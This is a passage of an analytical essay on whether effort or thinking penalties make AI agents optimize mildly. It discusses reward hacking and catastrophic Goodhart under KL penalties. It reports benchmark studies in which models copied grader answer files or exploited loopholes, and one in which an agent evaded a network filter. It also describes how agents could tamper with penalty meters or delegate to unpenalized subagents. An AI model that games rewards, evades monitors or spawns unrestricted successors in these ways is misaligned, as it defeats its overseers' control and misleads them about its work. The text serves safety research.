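A critic could say that the agent's basic nature hasn't changed, because it still maximizes a score, now with a penalty for thinking subtracted. Kinniment agrees that the agent is "at heart, still an EU [expected utility] maximiser". The agent stops at 0.8 only because continuing would lower its net score.

Economists have long been divided over satisficing in much the same way. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) identify two research traditions. In the first, researchers study choices under risk, model satisficing within standard economic theory and typically find it inferior to optimizing. In the second, they study choices under uncertainty, where satisficing strategies can be highly effective. The agent in the slot-machine problem fits the first tradition, because it calculates its threshold from known odds and a known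 price of thinking. Simon's house seller simply has a threshold, and would keep it even if thinking became free.

An agent penalized for thinking has reason to reduce or disable the penalty. In the slot-machine problem, the agent's expected net score before it starts equals its threshold. At a penalty of c = 0.02 per draw, it expects to find a plan worth 0.9 and lose 0.1 to the penalty for searching, which leaves 0.8. Cutting the penalty to 0.0002 per draw would raise its expected net score to 0.98, so it would give up as much as 0.18, the original penalty for nine draws, to get that reduction. Disabling the meter that measures its thinking would be worth nearly 0.2, half from avoiding the penalty and half from finding a more extreme plan. A satisficer with a fixed threshold of 0.8 and no penalty for thinking has no such incentive, because it will find an acceptable plan anyway.

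Kinniment's reply concerns agents that can change their own decision rules. The satisficer's indifference is then a weakness, because it has no reason to reject a rewrite that meets its threshold of 0.8. Suppose it could rewrite itself to accept only plans that score above 0.98. Its successor would choose a plan worth 0.99 on average, so the rewrite is acceptable. Kinniment makes the same contrast with a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the highest-scoring fraction of plans. Both are mild because of a special rule, which they may have no reason to keep. The agent penalized for thinking is mild without such a rule, and it has a good reason to refuse the rewrite. With a threshold of 0.98 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it would lose 1.00 on average while finding a plan worth 0.99, so its net score would fall from 0.8 to −0.01. Kinniment concludes that this sort of mildness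 "might be reflectively stable by default", meaning that an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to keep it.

The reply holds as long as thinking longer does real harm, as it does in intensive care, where delay hurts the patient no matter who wrote the assistant's program or how often it rewrites itself. But if designers add a penalty that depends on a meter reading, the agent can remove it by tampering with the meter. Kinniment notes that an agent that fully escapes the penalty will go back to full maximizing at its next decision. Tampering gains the agent nothing if its score depends on the computation itself. A penalty on each operation would also remove the benefit of faster hardware, since a faster chip carries out the same operations.

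Neither of these removes the gain from a better search method. Suppose the agent learns to ignore the worse half of all plans, so that every plan it draws scores between 0.5 and 1. At c = 0.02, its threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.86 and it needs 3.5 draws on average instead of five, so it thinks less but ends up with a more extreme plan. Its net score also rises to 0.86, so it would choose this change for itself. Reflective stability therefore preserves the trade-off between score and thinking, but it doesn't keep the threshold where the designers set it.

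A price on thinking does little to restrain an agent whose search method is already very good. Suppose the agent draws only from the top 1% of plans. At any price between 0.005 and 0.995, it takes exactly one draw and uses that plan, which scores 0.995 on average. That is more than the agent in the table got from 50 draws at a price of 0.0002. The designers can't correct this by raising the price, because above 0.995 the agent does nothing at all.

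## Extreme plans that cost little

Extreme plans can take little thought to find and little effort to carry out. An effort penalty ranks plans by effort, which may have little to do with how extreme they are. Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that an agent might settle on a plan that counts as "not actually trying that hard" but still turns the galaxies into pink cars, such as starting another AI system and leaving the work to it.

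### When a price favours honest work

Suppose an agent can either do its task honestly or exploit a flaw in its proxy. Honest work scores 0.95 and takes 10 units of effort, while the exploit scores 1.00 and takes 1 unit. At a price of λ per unit, the exploit's lead is

(1.00 − λ) − (0.95 − 10λ) = 0.05 + 9λ.

Raising the penalty rate λ therefore increases the exploit's lead over honest work, from 0.05 without a penalty to 0.14 at λ = 0.01 and 0.5 at λ = 0.05. Designers who noticed the exploit and raised λ would strengthen the agent's preference for it. Above λ = 0.095, honest work scores less than doing nothing, so the exploit is the only plan worth carrying out until λ reaches 1.

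A penalty on effort can also make an otherwise honest agent hack. Suppose the exploit scores only 0.90, which is 0.05 less than honest work. Without a penalty, the agent works honestly. But the exploit takes nine fewer units of effort, so the agent switches to it once the penalty per unit, λ, exceeds about 0.0056.

Now suppose the exploit scores 1.00 again but takes 100 units of effort. Honest work beats the exploit when 90λ exceeds 0.05, or when λ is above about 0.0006. It beats doing nothing as long as λ is below 0.095. Any λ between those limits makes the agent work honestly. The upper limit is about 170 times the lower one, so the designers have plenty of room for error in choosing λ.

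In general, let honest work score S and take effort C, and let the exploit score more, S′, and take effort C′. The agent works honestly if C′ is greater than C and

(S′ − S)/(C′ − C) < λ < S/C.

A penalty per unit of effort can satisfy both inequalities only if S/C is greater than S′/C′, meaning that honest work earns more score per unit of effort than the exploit. In the example with the 100-unit exploit, honest work earns 0.095 per unit and the exploit 0.01. If the exploit scored 20 for the same effort, it would earn 0.2 per unit, and any penalty large enough to make the agent prefer honest work to the exploit would also make it prefer doing nothing to honest work.

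Limiting the highest possible score therefore helps. If no plan can score more than 1, designers can find a penalty rate that defeats any single exploit that takes more than about 10.5 units. But the agent may have many exploits to choose from, and the same rate has to defeat them all. An exploit that scores 1.00 for 12 units raises the lowest workable rate to 0.025 per unit. If any exploit scores 1.00 for five units, no rate works, even if all the others take much more effort.

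An effort penalty does not account for the harm an exploit causes. If falsifying a spreadsheet and disabling a power station take the same effort and earn the same score, the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer falsifying the spreadsheet.

The effort an exploit takes per task also depends on how often the agent can reuse it. Suppose finding a flaw takes 99 units of effort, using it takes one, and doing a task honestly takes ten. On a single task, the exploit takes 100 units, so an effort penalty can rule it out. Over 100 tasks, it takes 199 units, or about two per task. Once the agent expects more than 11 such tasks, the exploit takes less effort than honest work, and a higher penalty makes it more attractive. This is a particular problem in training, where a model may encounter the same flaw thousands of times.

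### When the penalty is for unusual behaviour

Developers of language models already use a penalty of the same form, though it doesn't measure effort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train a base model to get a high predicted reward, while penalizing it for moving away from its original behaviour. They hope the reward model is accurate enough for answers like those the base model already gives.

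The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. The result is in nats, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. With U as the proxy reward, training maximizes the average of U minus β times the KL divergence, so β does the job that λ did for effort.

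*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward. The proxy reward U is V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the proxy's error. Whether the penalty protects depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target average reward, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as you like.

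The proof constructs such a policy by making very high rewards slightly more common. For a high threshold t and a constant c, the policy raises the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t and scales down the probability of all other answers to compensate. The answers above t each earn more than t, so together they add at least c to the average reward. As t increases, the policy gives these answers less often, so it behaves more like the base model. They also become rarer under the base model, which increases the penalty on each one, but when the rewards have a heavy tail, this increase is too small to stop the divergence from shrinking to zero.

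For example, suppose the chance that the base model's reward exceeds x is 1/x², as in the version of the slot-machine problem where a few plans had enormous scores. The average reward is then 2. The table shows the results for c = 10.

| Threshold (t) | Chance of exceeding it under the base model | Chance under the new policy | New average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
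| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100 million | 22 | 0.0000002 |

The result follows the same logic as the condition on score per unit of effort. An answer with probability q under the base model adds roughly ln(1/q) nats to the penalty each time the new policy gives it. In the example, that is about 14 nats for rewards above 1,000 and 28 nats for rewards above a million. The reward rises a thousandfold while the penalty only doubles, so the most extreme answers always give the most reward per nat.

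True value, V, doesn't rise with the proxy, because the new policy almost always behaves exactly like the base model, and rare answers can't change V's average much if V is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the divergence approaches zero, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that the result also applies to language models, which build an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and earn a reward that depends only on the finished text.

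The construction fails with light tails. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is e^(−x), so that the base model's average is 1. Raising the average to 21 takes at least 17 nats, and concentrating on rarer and higher rewards doesn't reduce that. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any light-tailed distribution, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain, and the gain disappears as the divergence approaches zero. If V and X are also independent, and V has no upper limit, true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a weaker penalty gives a better result.

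Whether errors have heavy or light tails also matters for a satisficer. Kwa and colleagues consider one that picks at random among the answers above its threshold. Suppose errors are independent of true value. If they have much heavier tails than true value, the average true value of the accepted answers falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises, because almost every accepted answer has one enormous error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted answers rises without limit as the threshold rises.

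Light tails offer much less protection if error and true value are related. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy has no error for answers worth less than −1 or more than 1. For the mediocre answers in between, its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the proxy is right on average at every true value. But about one answer in 800 is a mediocre one that the proxy scores above 6, while only about one in a billion is actually worth more than 6. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields mediocre answers, even though neither the error nor the true value has a heavy tail.

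Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two small open models and found that most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. The highest-reward text they found with an automated search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that optimizing a reward model too hard made answers worse in earlier experiments because error and true value were dependent.

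The theorem also shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on KL divergence. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how severe the hacks are. More severe hacks use up more of the allowed divergence, so the policy has to compensate by hacking less often or letting quality fall. If hacking already brings in most of the reward, the policy loses much less reward by letting quality fall than by hacking less often.

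A proxy with an upper limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart, just as a maximum score of 1 helped with effort. Kwa and colleagues warn that the limit can cause a different error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent whose reward stops changing once gains or losses reach a certain size has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses.

KL divergence measures how unusual an agent's behaviour is, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to energy or time. A language model uses about as much computation to write a hack as to write an honest answer of the same length, however improbable the hack is. Experiments are needed to determine whether real exploits take less effort than honest work.

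### How much effort real exploits take

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on multi-step tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, the model had to search a 50-megabyte log and list the entries that matched certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers in the task folder, meant for the grading program, and copied them. That took two calls, and the grader marked the answers correct. If each call lowered the score by λ, the shortcut would score about 6λ higher than the honest method, so any penalty on tool calls would favour it.

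Most models in the benchmark rarely took such shortcuts, and the rate ranged from 0% to 13.9% of runs across models. But models that almost never took them on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman also tested simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files. With that change, o3 did the log task honestly. Together, the changes cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without reducing task success. Blocking a shortcut this way makes the effort it requires effectively unlimited, which no value of λ can do.

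A model may also hide how little work it needs. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out their working in a chain of thought. They used reinforcement learning to train several open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on maths and coding problems with deliberate loopholes. Some maths problems began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In others, the reward program accepted any negative number, and one model reasoned its way to 22 and then answered −22. In one coding version, any program that contained the word "else" earned full reward.

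Their method, TRACE, cuts off the chain of thought at various points and makes the model answer immediately. For maths, they averaged the reward over five sampled answers at each point. They plotted the average reward against the percentage of the chain written, and used the area under the curve as the score. The area is larger for a model that uses a loophole, because it can get the reward almost at once, while a model that needs to reason gets little until near the end. Wang and colleagues classify an answer as hacking if its area exceeds the average for the same model before training.

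The paper compared TRACE with a larger language model that read each chain of thought for signs of cheating. It used the F1 score, which is 1 if a method flags every hack and nothing else. On a trained three-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths and 0.6 in coding, while the larger model scored about 0.7 and less than 0.1. Across several models, TRACE did over 65% better in maths and over 30% better in coding than the strongest model that read the chains of thought.

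TRACE measures how much reasoning a model needs, which can differ greatly from how much it writes. During training, chain-of-thought length and KL divergence from the starting model changed in much the same way whether or not the model hacked. A length penalty would therefore not have singled out the hacking models. It might have helped them, because a model that can earn the reward from its first few lines could drop the rest and still earn it, whereas an honest model needs most of its text. In one coding setup, the smallest model learned an exploit that involved no chain of thought.

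Penalizing high TRACE scores in training might not work either. Wang and colleagues expect, though they haven't tested it, that a model would learn to hack in a way that shows only once its chain of thought is complete.

One experiment made the exploit take more work by replacing the answer in the prompt with a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to use the plain answer within a few training steps and took longer to exploit the calculations, but by the end of training it earned nearly the full reward in every version. A short calculation still takes much less work than a hard maths problem, so making the exploit harder only delayed it. The delay would matter if developers stopped training early. The model also had to write out the calculation, which made the hack easier to spot.

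### When honest work becomes harder

If relative effort drives hacking, agents should hack more when honest work is difficult. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on three machine-learning tasks with artificial data. Each agent had to write a program that predicted a target value from 50 measurements, and could see the program's score on a public test. Every task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up a user's past values instead of predicting anything.

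Two language models judged every run, and 57.1% of their judgments classified the submitted program as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make an honest pattern easier to find, and that agents take the shortcut more often when it remains the easiest way to get a high score. Hacking did not fall steadily with more data on the task with repeated users or devices, which also had the highest overall rate, at 82.5%.

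This evidence doesn't separate the effect of effort from the effect of score. With 100 rows, the agent must fit 50 measurements using only 80 training rows, so an honest program is likely to predict badly however hard the agent works. More data may therefore reduce hacking by raising the honest score S, without changing the effort C. Every agent was also told that simpler programs were better, all else being equal, and to weigh added complexity against any improvement. That resembles a mild effort penalty, but the experiment can't show whether it affected hacking because no agents went without it.

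Another result suggests that agents sometimes leave an easy exploit alone. In one task, the labels were coin flips, so no honest program could expect to beat 50% accuracy. The test file contained the correct labels, which were easy to copy, though the instructions forbade it. Only 16.3% of judgments found hacking. The rate is low partly because the judges counted reading the labels as hacking only if the submitted program used them. The two judges also disagreed more on this task than on the others. Even so, relative effort alone can't explain a rate that low.

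*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty of the honest task and of the exploit separately. Language models played text games with access to a simulated file system. The files included a hidden solution in some games and the game's source code, with a deliberate bug, in others. The software recorded whenever a model read the solution or used the bug, so the researchers didn't need another model to judge what counted as a hack.

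One experiment made the honest task harder by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Across most of the five models and three games, hacking increased with each level of difficulty. The Wordle version is particularly relevant because it limits honest effort directly, from six guesses at the easiest level to two at the hardest. With two guesses, a model is unlikely to win honestly, but it can still read files without limit because file operations don't count as turns. A cap that covers honest work but not the exploit can therefore push an agent towards the exploit. The estimates are rough, since each model played only ten games at each level of each puzzle.

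An appendix describes the opposite experiment, in which Wordle stayed the same and the solution became harder to reach. At level 0, the instructions gave the solution's exact location. At level 1, the solution was among other files in the home folder, and at higher levels it was deeper in a larger set of folders. At level 5, it was also encrypted, with the key in a separate folder. Each model played 30 times at each level, and hacking fell as the level rose. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time at level 0 and never at any higher level.

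Roth and colleagues take this as evidence that models respond to the effort an exploit requires. But a model may fail to find a file several folders deep without ever deciding that the search isn't worth the effort. Also, at level 0 only, the model learns from its instructions where the solution is, so it may assume that it has permission to use it.

In another experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. Two of the five models never hacked. The other three often took several games to find the solution file, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. That fits the idea that finding an exploit takes much more effort than reusing it. A large enough effort penalty might discourage the first search, but if the agent found the exploit anyway, the same penalty would encourage reuse.

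### Testing the penalty itself

These experiments show that exploits are often easy and that models hack more when honest work gets harder, but not what happens when an agent loses score for effort. Researchers could test that by training the same model on the same tasks with and without an effort penalty and counting the exploits, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

Roth and colleagues came fairly close to testing this when they varied the wording of their instructions. One version told the model only to win, while another told it to win in as few turns as possible and promised rewards for winning and punishment for mistakes. Since reading files uses no turns, a model that tried to save turns should have hacked more. The wording made little difference, though, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under the more demanding instructions. This counts slightly against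 the simple prediction. However, the more demanding version changed the stakes as well as the pressure to be quick, and a model that ignored the instruction didn't lose any reward.

Other researchers have tested actual penalties without counting exploits. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) compares agents trained with planning penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.005 per token. The penalized agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but scored about as well. The suggested explanation is that practised agents no longer need to write their plans out. The similar scores don't show whether the agents still did the task as intended, because a successful exploit would also keep the score high. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines whether models' chains of thought still reveal how they reached their answers after three kinds of training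 for shorter reasoning. The results are relevant to how easily people can detect exploits, but they don't measure how often models choose them.

Researchers could test this condition directly by training models to play the games Roth and colleagues built, penalizing every guess and file operation, and varying how hard the solution is to reach. If relative effort matters as the condition predicts, the penalty should increase hacking when the solution is in the home folder and reduce it when reaching the file takes more effort than playing honestly. If file operations remained unpenalized, as they are now, penalizing guesses should increase hacking even when the solution is encrypted.

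## Handing the work to subagents, tools and the environment

In the word games that Roth and colleagues used, the models could read files without using a turn. Similarly, an effort penalty that counts only the agent's own effort leaves out work done by other systems. The agent can then reduce its penalty by getting another system to do the task, and that system may not optimize mildly.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, that a lazy AI would build a harder-working mind to do its work, just as a lazy person would welcome a harder-working servant. An agent that doesn't dislike work, but simply gets the job done and then stops, might do the same, since building that mind might be as easy as doing the job and nothing in its goals rules that out.

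### When delegation pays

Suppose an agent needs 10 units of effort to do a task alone. It could instead build a subagent, another optimizing system that does part of its work. Building the subagent takes 100 units, and each task then takes one unit for giving instructions. The subagent saves effort only if there are at least twelve tasks. Eleven tasks take 110 units alone and 111 with the subagent, while twelve take 120 and 112.

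The penalty per unit of effort, λ, is the same whether the agent does the tasks itself or delegates them, so changing λ affects how much the agent gains from delegating but not the break-even point. Over 100 tasks, the subagent saves 800 units of effort, a gain of 8 at λ = 0.01 and 40 at λ = 0.05.

A penalty high enough to stop the agent from doing tasks itself may still leave delegation worthwhile. If each task is worth 1, the agent won't do any tasks itself once λ is above 0.1. At λ = 0.5, it would still gain from building the subagent if it expected more than 100 tasks, because each delegated task would be worth 1 and incur a penalty of 0.5.

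An agent that considered only the current task wouldn't build this subagent, since that would take 101 units instead of 10. But if a suitable system already exists and starting it takes less than nine units, delegating uses fewer units even on the first task.

The subagent may also do more work than the agent would have done. In the earlier example with slower returns, an agent working alone at λ = 0.01 uses 9 units when success is worth 1, for a net score of 0.81. A subagent with no penalty could keep working until success was almost certain, so the agent would gain from delegating if the setup took less than about 19 units. If success is worth 10,000, that limit rises to about 1,999 units, so the incentive to delegate is strongest on the most important tasks.

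A satisficer has a weaker reason to delegate, which Stuart Armstrong explained in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). On average, a maximizer will score at least as high as a satisficer with the same scoring function. So a satisficer with a complicated plan that meets its threshold could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. Readers objected that a satisficer whose plan already meets the threshold has no need to change.

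One commenter described a case where a satisficer does need to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its threshold. An agent with a threshold of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and it will get 10 if it refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse, so it expects 9. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself.

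In most cases, doing the task and building a maximizer to do it both meet the satisficer's threshold, so the satisficer is indifferent between them. Adding an effort penalty makes the agent prefer whichever option takes it less effort, which means building the maximizer if that is easier than doing the task.

### Where the work can go

In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong applies this to resource limits. An AI whose goal is to achieve something within a set number of computer cycles could create a subagent with the same goal but no cycle limit, as long as creating it stayed within the limit. Armstrong says the same works for energy limits. His follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), adds limits on negentropy, which is roughly the usable order that any physical process consumes. These limits are all written into the AI's goal. A cap enforced by controlling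 the power supply also covers any subagent that draws on the same supply, but not one that runs elsewhere.

A subagent may also outlast the agent that made it. Armstrong notes that an agent may paint its car and switch itself off without having any reason to switch off its subagents. An agent can create a subagent by accident, too. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that much optimization in practice finds "a thing that is able to itself search for a solution". An agent penalized for searching could search only briefly and still produce a plan that does a great deal of searching.

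The agent could also replace itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" its own laziness if that took little enough effort. Kinniment argues that the penalty is reflectively stable, because a more thorough successor would be penalized for its extra thinking, which gives the agent a reason not to create one. But that reason disappears if the penalty doesn't cover the successor. In the slot-machine problem, an agent that loses 0.02 for each plan it examines expects a net score of 0.8. A successor on another computer, free of the penalty, could search until it found a plan worth almost 1. The agent would gain from starting the successor if that took less effort than examining ten plans.

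The change can be small. Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that at many steps in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranking option is as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. A reader of Armstrong's 2015 post suggested denying AIs access to their own source code. Armstrong replied that this adds another safeguard that could fail, and that an AI might work out how it functions by watching itself run. He added that a world that has built one AI will have plenty of tools for building others.

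An agent with access to outside tools can hand off work without building anything. A request to another AI system might start a quick lookup or several hours of work, and sending it takes the agent about the same effort either way. Agents can sometimes reach such services even when developers try to prevent it. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, though this doesn't mean an effort penalty was involved.

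An agent can also hand work to people. Armstrong asks whether an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a corporation counts as a subagent. In a few seconds, an agent can write a message that keeps its reader busy for a month. People tire, ask questions and refuse, so they may restrain a plan more than software would. But they can also do things that the agent lacks the ability or legal right to do, such as sign a lease.

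Finally, the agent can build something that keeps shaping the world without much thought. Yudkowsky's example is a thermostat, which keeps one part of the environment at a particular temperature. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggests a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, which is far from a maximizer but still extremely dangerous. If building the first machine took 100 units of effort and the number of machines doubled each day, there would be more than a trillion after 40 days, but the agent's own effort would still be 100 units.

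### Charging for what descendants do

The obvious fix is to make the penalty cover the effort of everything the agent creates. Suppose the subagent uses 10 units on each task, on top of the agent's one unit for instructions. The total for n tasks is then 100 + 11n units, which is more than the 10n units the agent would use alone. If the subagent needs only 5 units per task, delegation reduces the total effort when there are more than 25 tasks, which designers would probably welcome.

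It is hard to decide which later effort the agent is responsible for. Kinniment wants the penalty to cover thinking that the agent delegates or leaves to successors, but not all future human thought. Counting every computation that follows from the agent's actions would include the thoughts of anyone who saw the pink car.

Designers might penalize only effort that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing, but this would discourage the agent from saving lives. Suppose it stops an epidemic and saves 1,000 people, who live for another 40 years. They will think for more than 200 million waking hours, all of which would count against the agent. If reductions in later thought count in its favour, the agent would gain by letting more people die.

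Leaving human thought out of the total avoids this, but then the agent can delegate to people without penalty. It could also persuade a person to start the subagent, then claim that the subagent was that person's project. Counting only effort that the agent meant to cause would exclude most human thought but still include the work of people the agent hires. Someone would then have to establish what the agent meant, and the penalty would miss optimizers that the agent created by accident. Yudkowsky thinks the penalty should count those, even when they arise as an easy side effect.

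Computation is much easier to attribute when it stays on a single company's computers. If software records which process started which, and every process belongs to some task, the penalty can cover the total computation of a process and all its descendants. An agent that can reach the internet or talk to people can get work done that those records don't cover.

### Requiring subagents to be mild, or forbidding them

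Designers could require every subagent to be as mild as the agent that made it, instead of adding up the subagents' effort. Yudkowsky suggests that building an AI that optimizes with mildness θ could count as a θ-mild solution, where θ is a degree of mildness.

But many mild subagents can add up to an extreme search. In the slot-machine problem with a penalty of 0.02 per plan, a single agent has only a 0.5% chance of choosing a plan from the top 0.1%. If an agent starts 1,000 of these subagents and uses the best plan they find, the chance rises to 99.3%. Picking the best plan takes the agent little effort, because a short program can sort the results. The designers could make all the subagents share one penalty, but they would then have to trace every subagent's effort again.

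The agent may also be unable to tell whether its subagent is mild. Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents that build successors much more intelligent than themselves. The original agent chooses what to build, but the successor may understand the consequences far better.

A rule about subagents also needs a definition of a subagent. Armstrong's best idea in 2015 was to look for something that reacts to events and plans ahead. For example, a meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large influence on the future, so if something diverts it, that suggests an agent is at work. He added that an AI could program its subagents not to react in the way the definition describes. In 2016, he concluded that any imperfect definition gives an AI a reason to create a subagent that falls just outside it.

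He then tries to define subagents by how much information they process. A paperclip is behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door permanently seals the others. An AI programs a robot to fetch the paperclip and goes to sleep. An announcement then gives the paperclip's location. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that understands the announcement always succeeds. The difference in success rates gives a rough scale of how much of an agent the robot is.

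But the scale doesn't measure danger. Armstrong adds a guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and an unarmed one has to bargain or deceive. The robot with the bomb therefore processes the least information while doing the most harm. Armstrong expects the approach to fail "without something more".

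Forbidding delegation would also require defining it, and would rule out much ordinary work. Yudkowsky says that a satisficer's mildness is assured only if it thinks with fixed methods that don't maximize, and builds nothing "more complicated than a pocket calculator". A programming agent couldn't follow such a rule, because every program it writes does work on its behalf. Armstrong notes that limiting an AI to a specific set of outputs can prevent it from creating subagents. This would work for a chess program that can output only moves, but an AI that gives written advice can still influence the people who read it.

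Designers might instead accept that the agent will create subagents, and try to limit the subagents' influence on the world. Armstrong says most methods for reducing an AI's impact work this way, since they apply whether the AI acts directly or through a subagent. The subagents could still exploit any hole in the definition of influence.

### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

A quantilizer, which picks at random from its highest-scoring options, may have a built-in reason not to hand its work to a maximizer. Yudkowsky says on Arbital that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, isn't indifferent to turning itself into a maximizer or building a more powerful optimizer. Kinniment, by contrast, doubts that a quantilizer has any reason to keep its random selection rule.

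The disagreement depends partly on what the quantilizer samples. Yudkowsky describes one that aims for a random outcome from the top 1% of possible outcomes, and so avoids narrowing down the future too much. A maximizer would steer the future towards a very small set of outcomes, so this quantilizer has a reason not to build one, even if the maximizer would do the steering.

A quantilizer that samples from the actions an ordinary agent might take has no such reason. Starting a maximizer may take one command, which counts as a single action however much it narrows the future. The quantilizer's protection is that ordinary agents rarely start maximizers. If they do so in one of every million actions, a quantilizer that picks from the best 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in each decision. That is a low risk for one decision, but it could reach 63% over 10,000 decisions. If the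 ordinary actions come from programmers who often run optimizers, even a single decision may carry a substantial risk.

### Whether a flawed penalty can protect itself

Kinniment accepts that an agent could avoid a badly designed thinking penalty by delegating, but argues that the penalty may make the agent less likely to discover this. At the start, the agent hasn't delegated anything, so thinking still lowers its score, and it takes the first plan that is good enough. If plenty of harmless plans are good enough, it will probably choose one of those.

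The slot-machine problem shows how much this might help. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a way to delegate, and all such plans score very highly. With a penalty of 0.02 per plan examined, the agent accepts any plan in the top 20%, so it has a 0.05% chance of choosing delegation. With a penalty of 0.0002, it accepts only the top 2%, and the chance rises to 0.5%. With no penalty, it may examine every plan and be certain to choose delegation. Even a penalty with an obvious loophole could therefore make a single decision much safer.

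The protection weakens over a long series of decisions. With a 0.1% chance of escape at each step, the chance that the agent hasn't escaped after 1,000 steps is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If the risk of escape is 1 in 1,000 per step, the chance of no escape in 10,000 steps is less than 1 in 20,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the risk per step must be about 1 in 100,000. Kinniment likewise says, without giving numbers, that the method needs a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some additional safeguard.

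An agent that fully escapes the penalty once no longer optimizes mildly, and a partial escape makes further escapes more likely. In the slot-machine problem, halving the penalty per plan raises the chance of choosing delegation by about 40%, and halving it ten times makes delegation 32 times as likely. Kinniment warns that the agent could therefore switch quite suddenly from satisficing to maximizing.

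The argument also depends on the agent finding plans more or less at random. An experienced agent may think of delegation first, because it has worked before. Training makes this more likely. If an agent tries delegation in 0.1% of a million training runs, it does so about 1,000 times, and each time a high score can reinforce the habit. The penalty makes the agent search less on each run, but training still compares all million runs. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents.

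### Penalties on tool calls

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to demonstrate these problems in the machine-learning systems of the time. Current language models routinely delegate work, and developers have begun to penalize delegation because it is slow and expensive.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, a different group from the one that developed TRACE, trained models to call a search engine or run code only when necessary. They measured effort by the number of tool calls. In one version of the method, the reward for a correct answer after m calls is multiplied by

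cos(πm/(2m + c)),

where c controls how quickly the reward falls. If c is 2, for example, a model that answers correctly gets the full reward with no calls, 71% of it with one, 50% with two and 38% with three. The multiplier never reaches zero, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however many calls it took. A price that designers subtract from the score can make doing nothing the best choice, but this one can't.

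The method cut tool calls by up to 68.3% while keeping accuracy comparable. It penalizes tool calls but not the length of a model's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues wanted this because they worried that models were handing over reasoning they could do themselves. A penalty on reasoning length would instead encourage models to hand more of it to tools.

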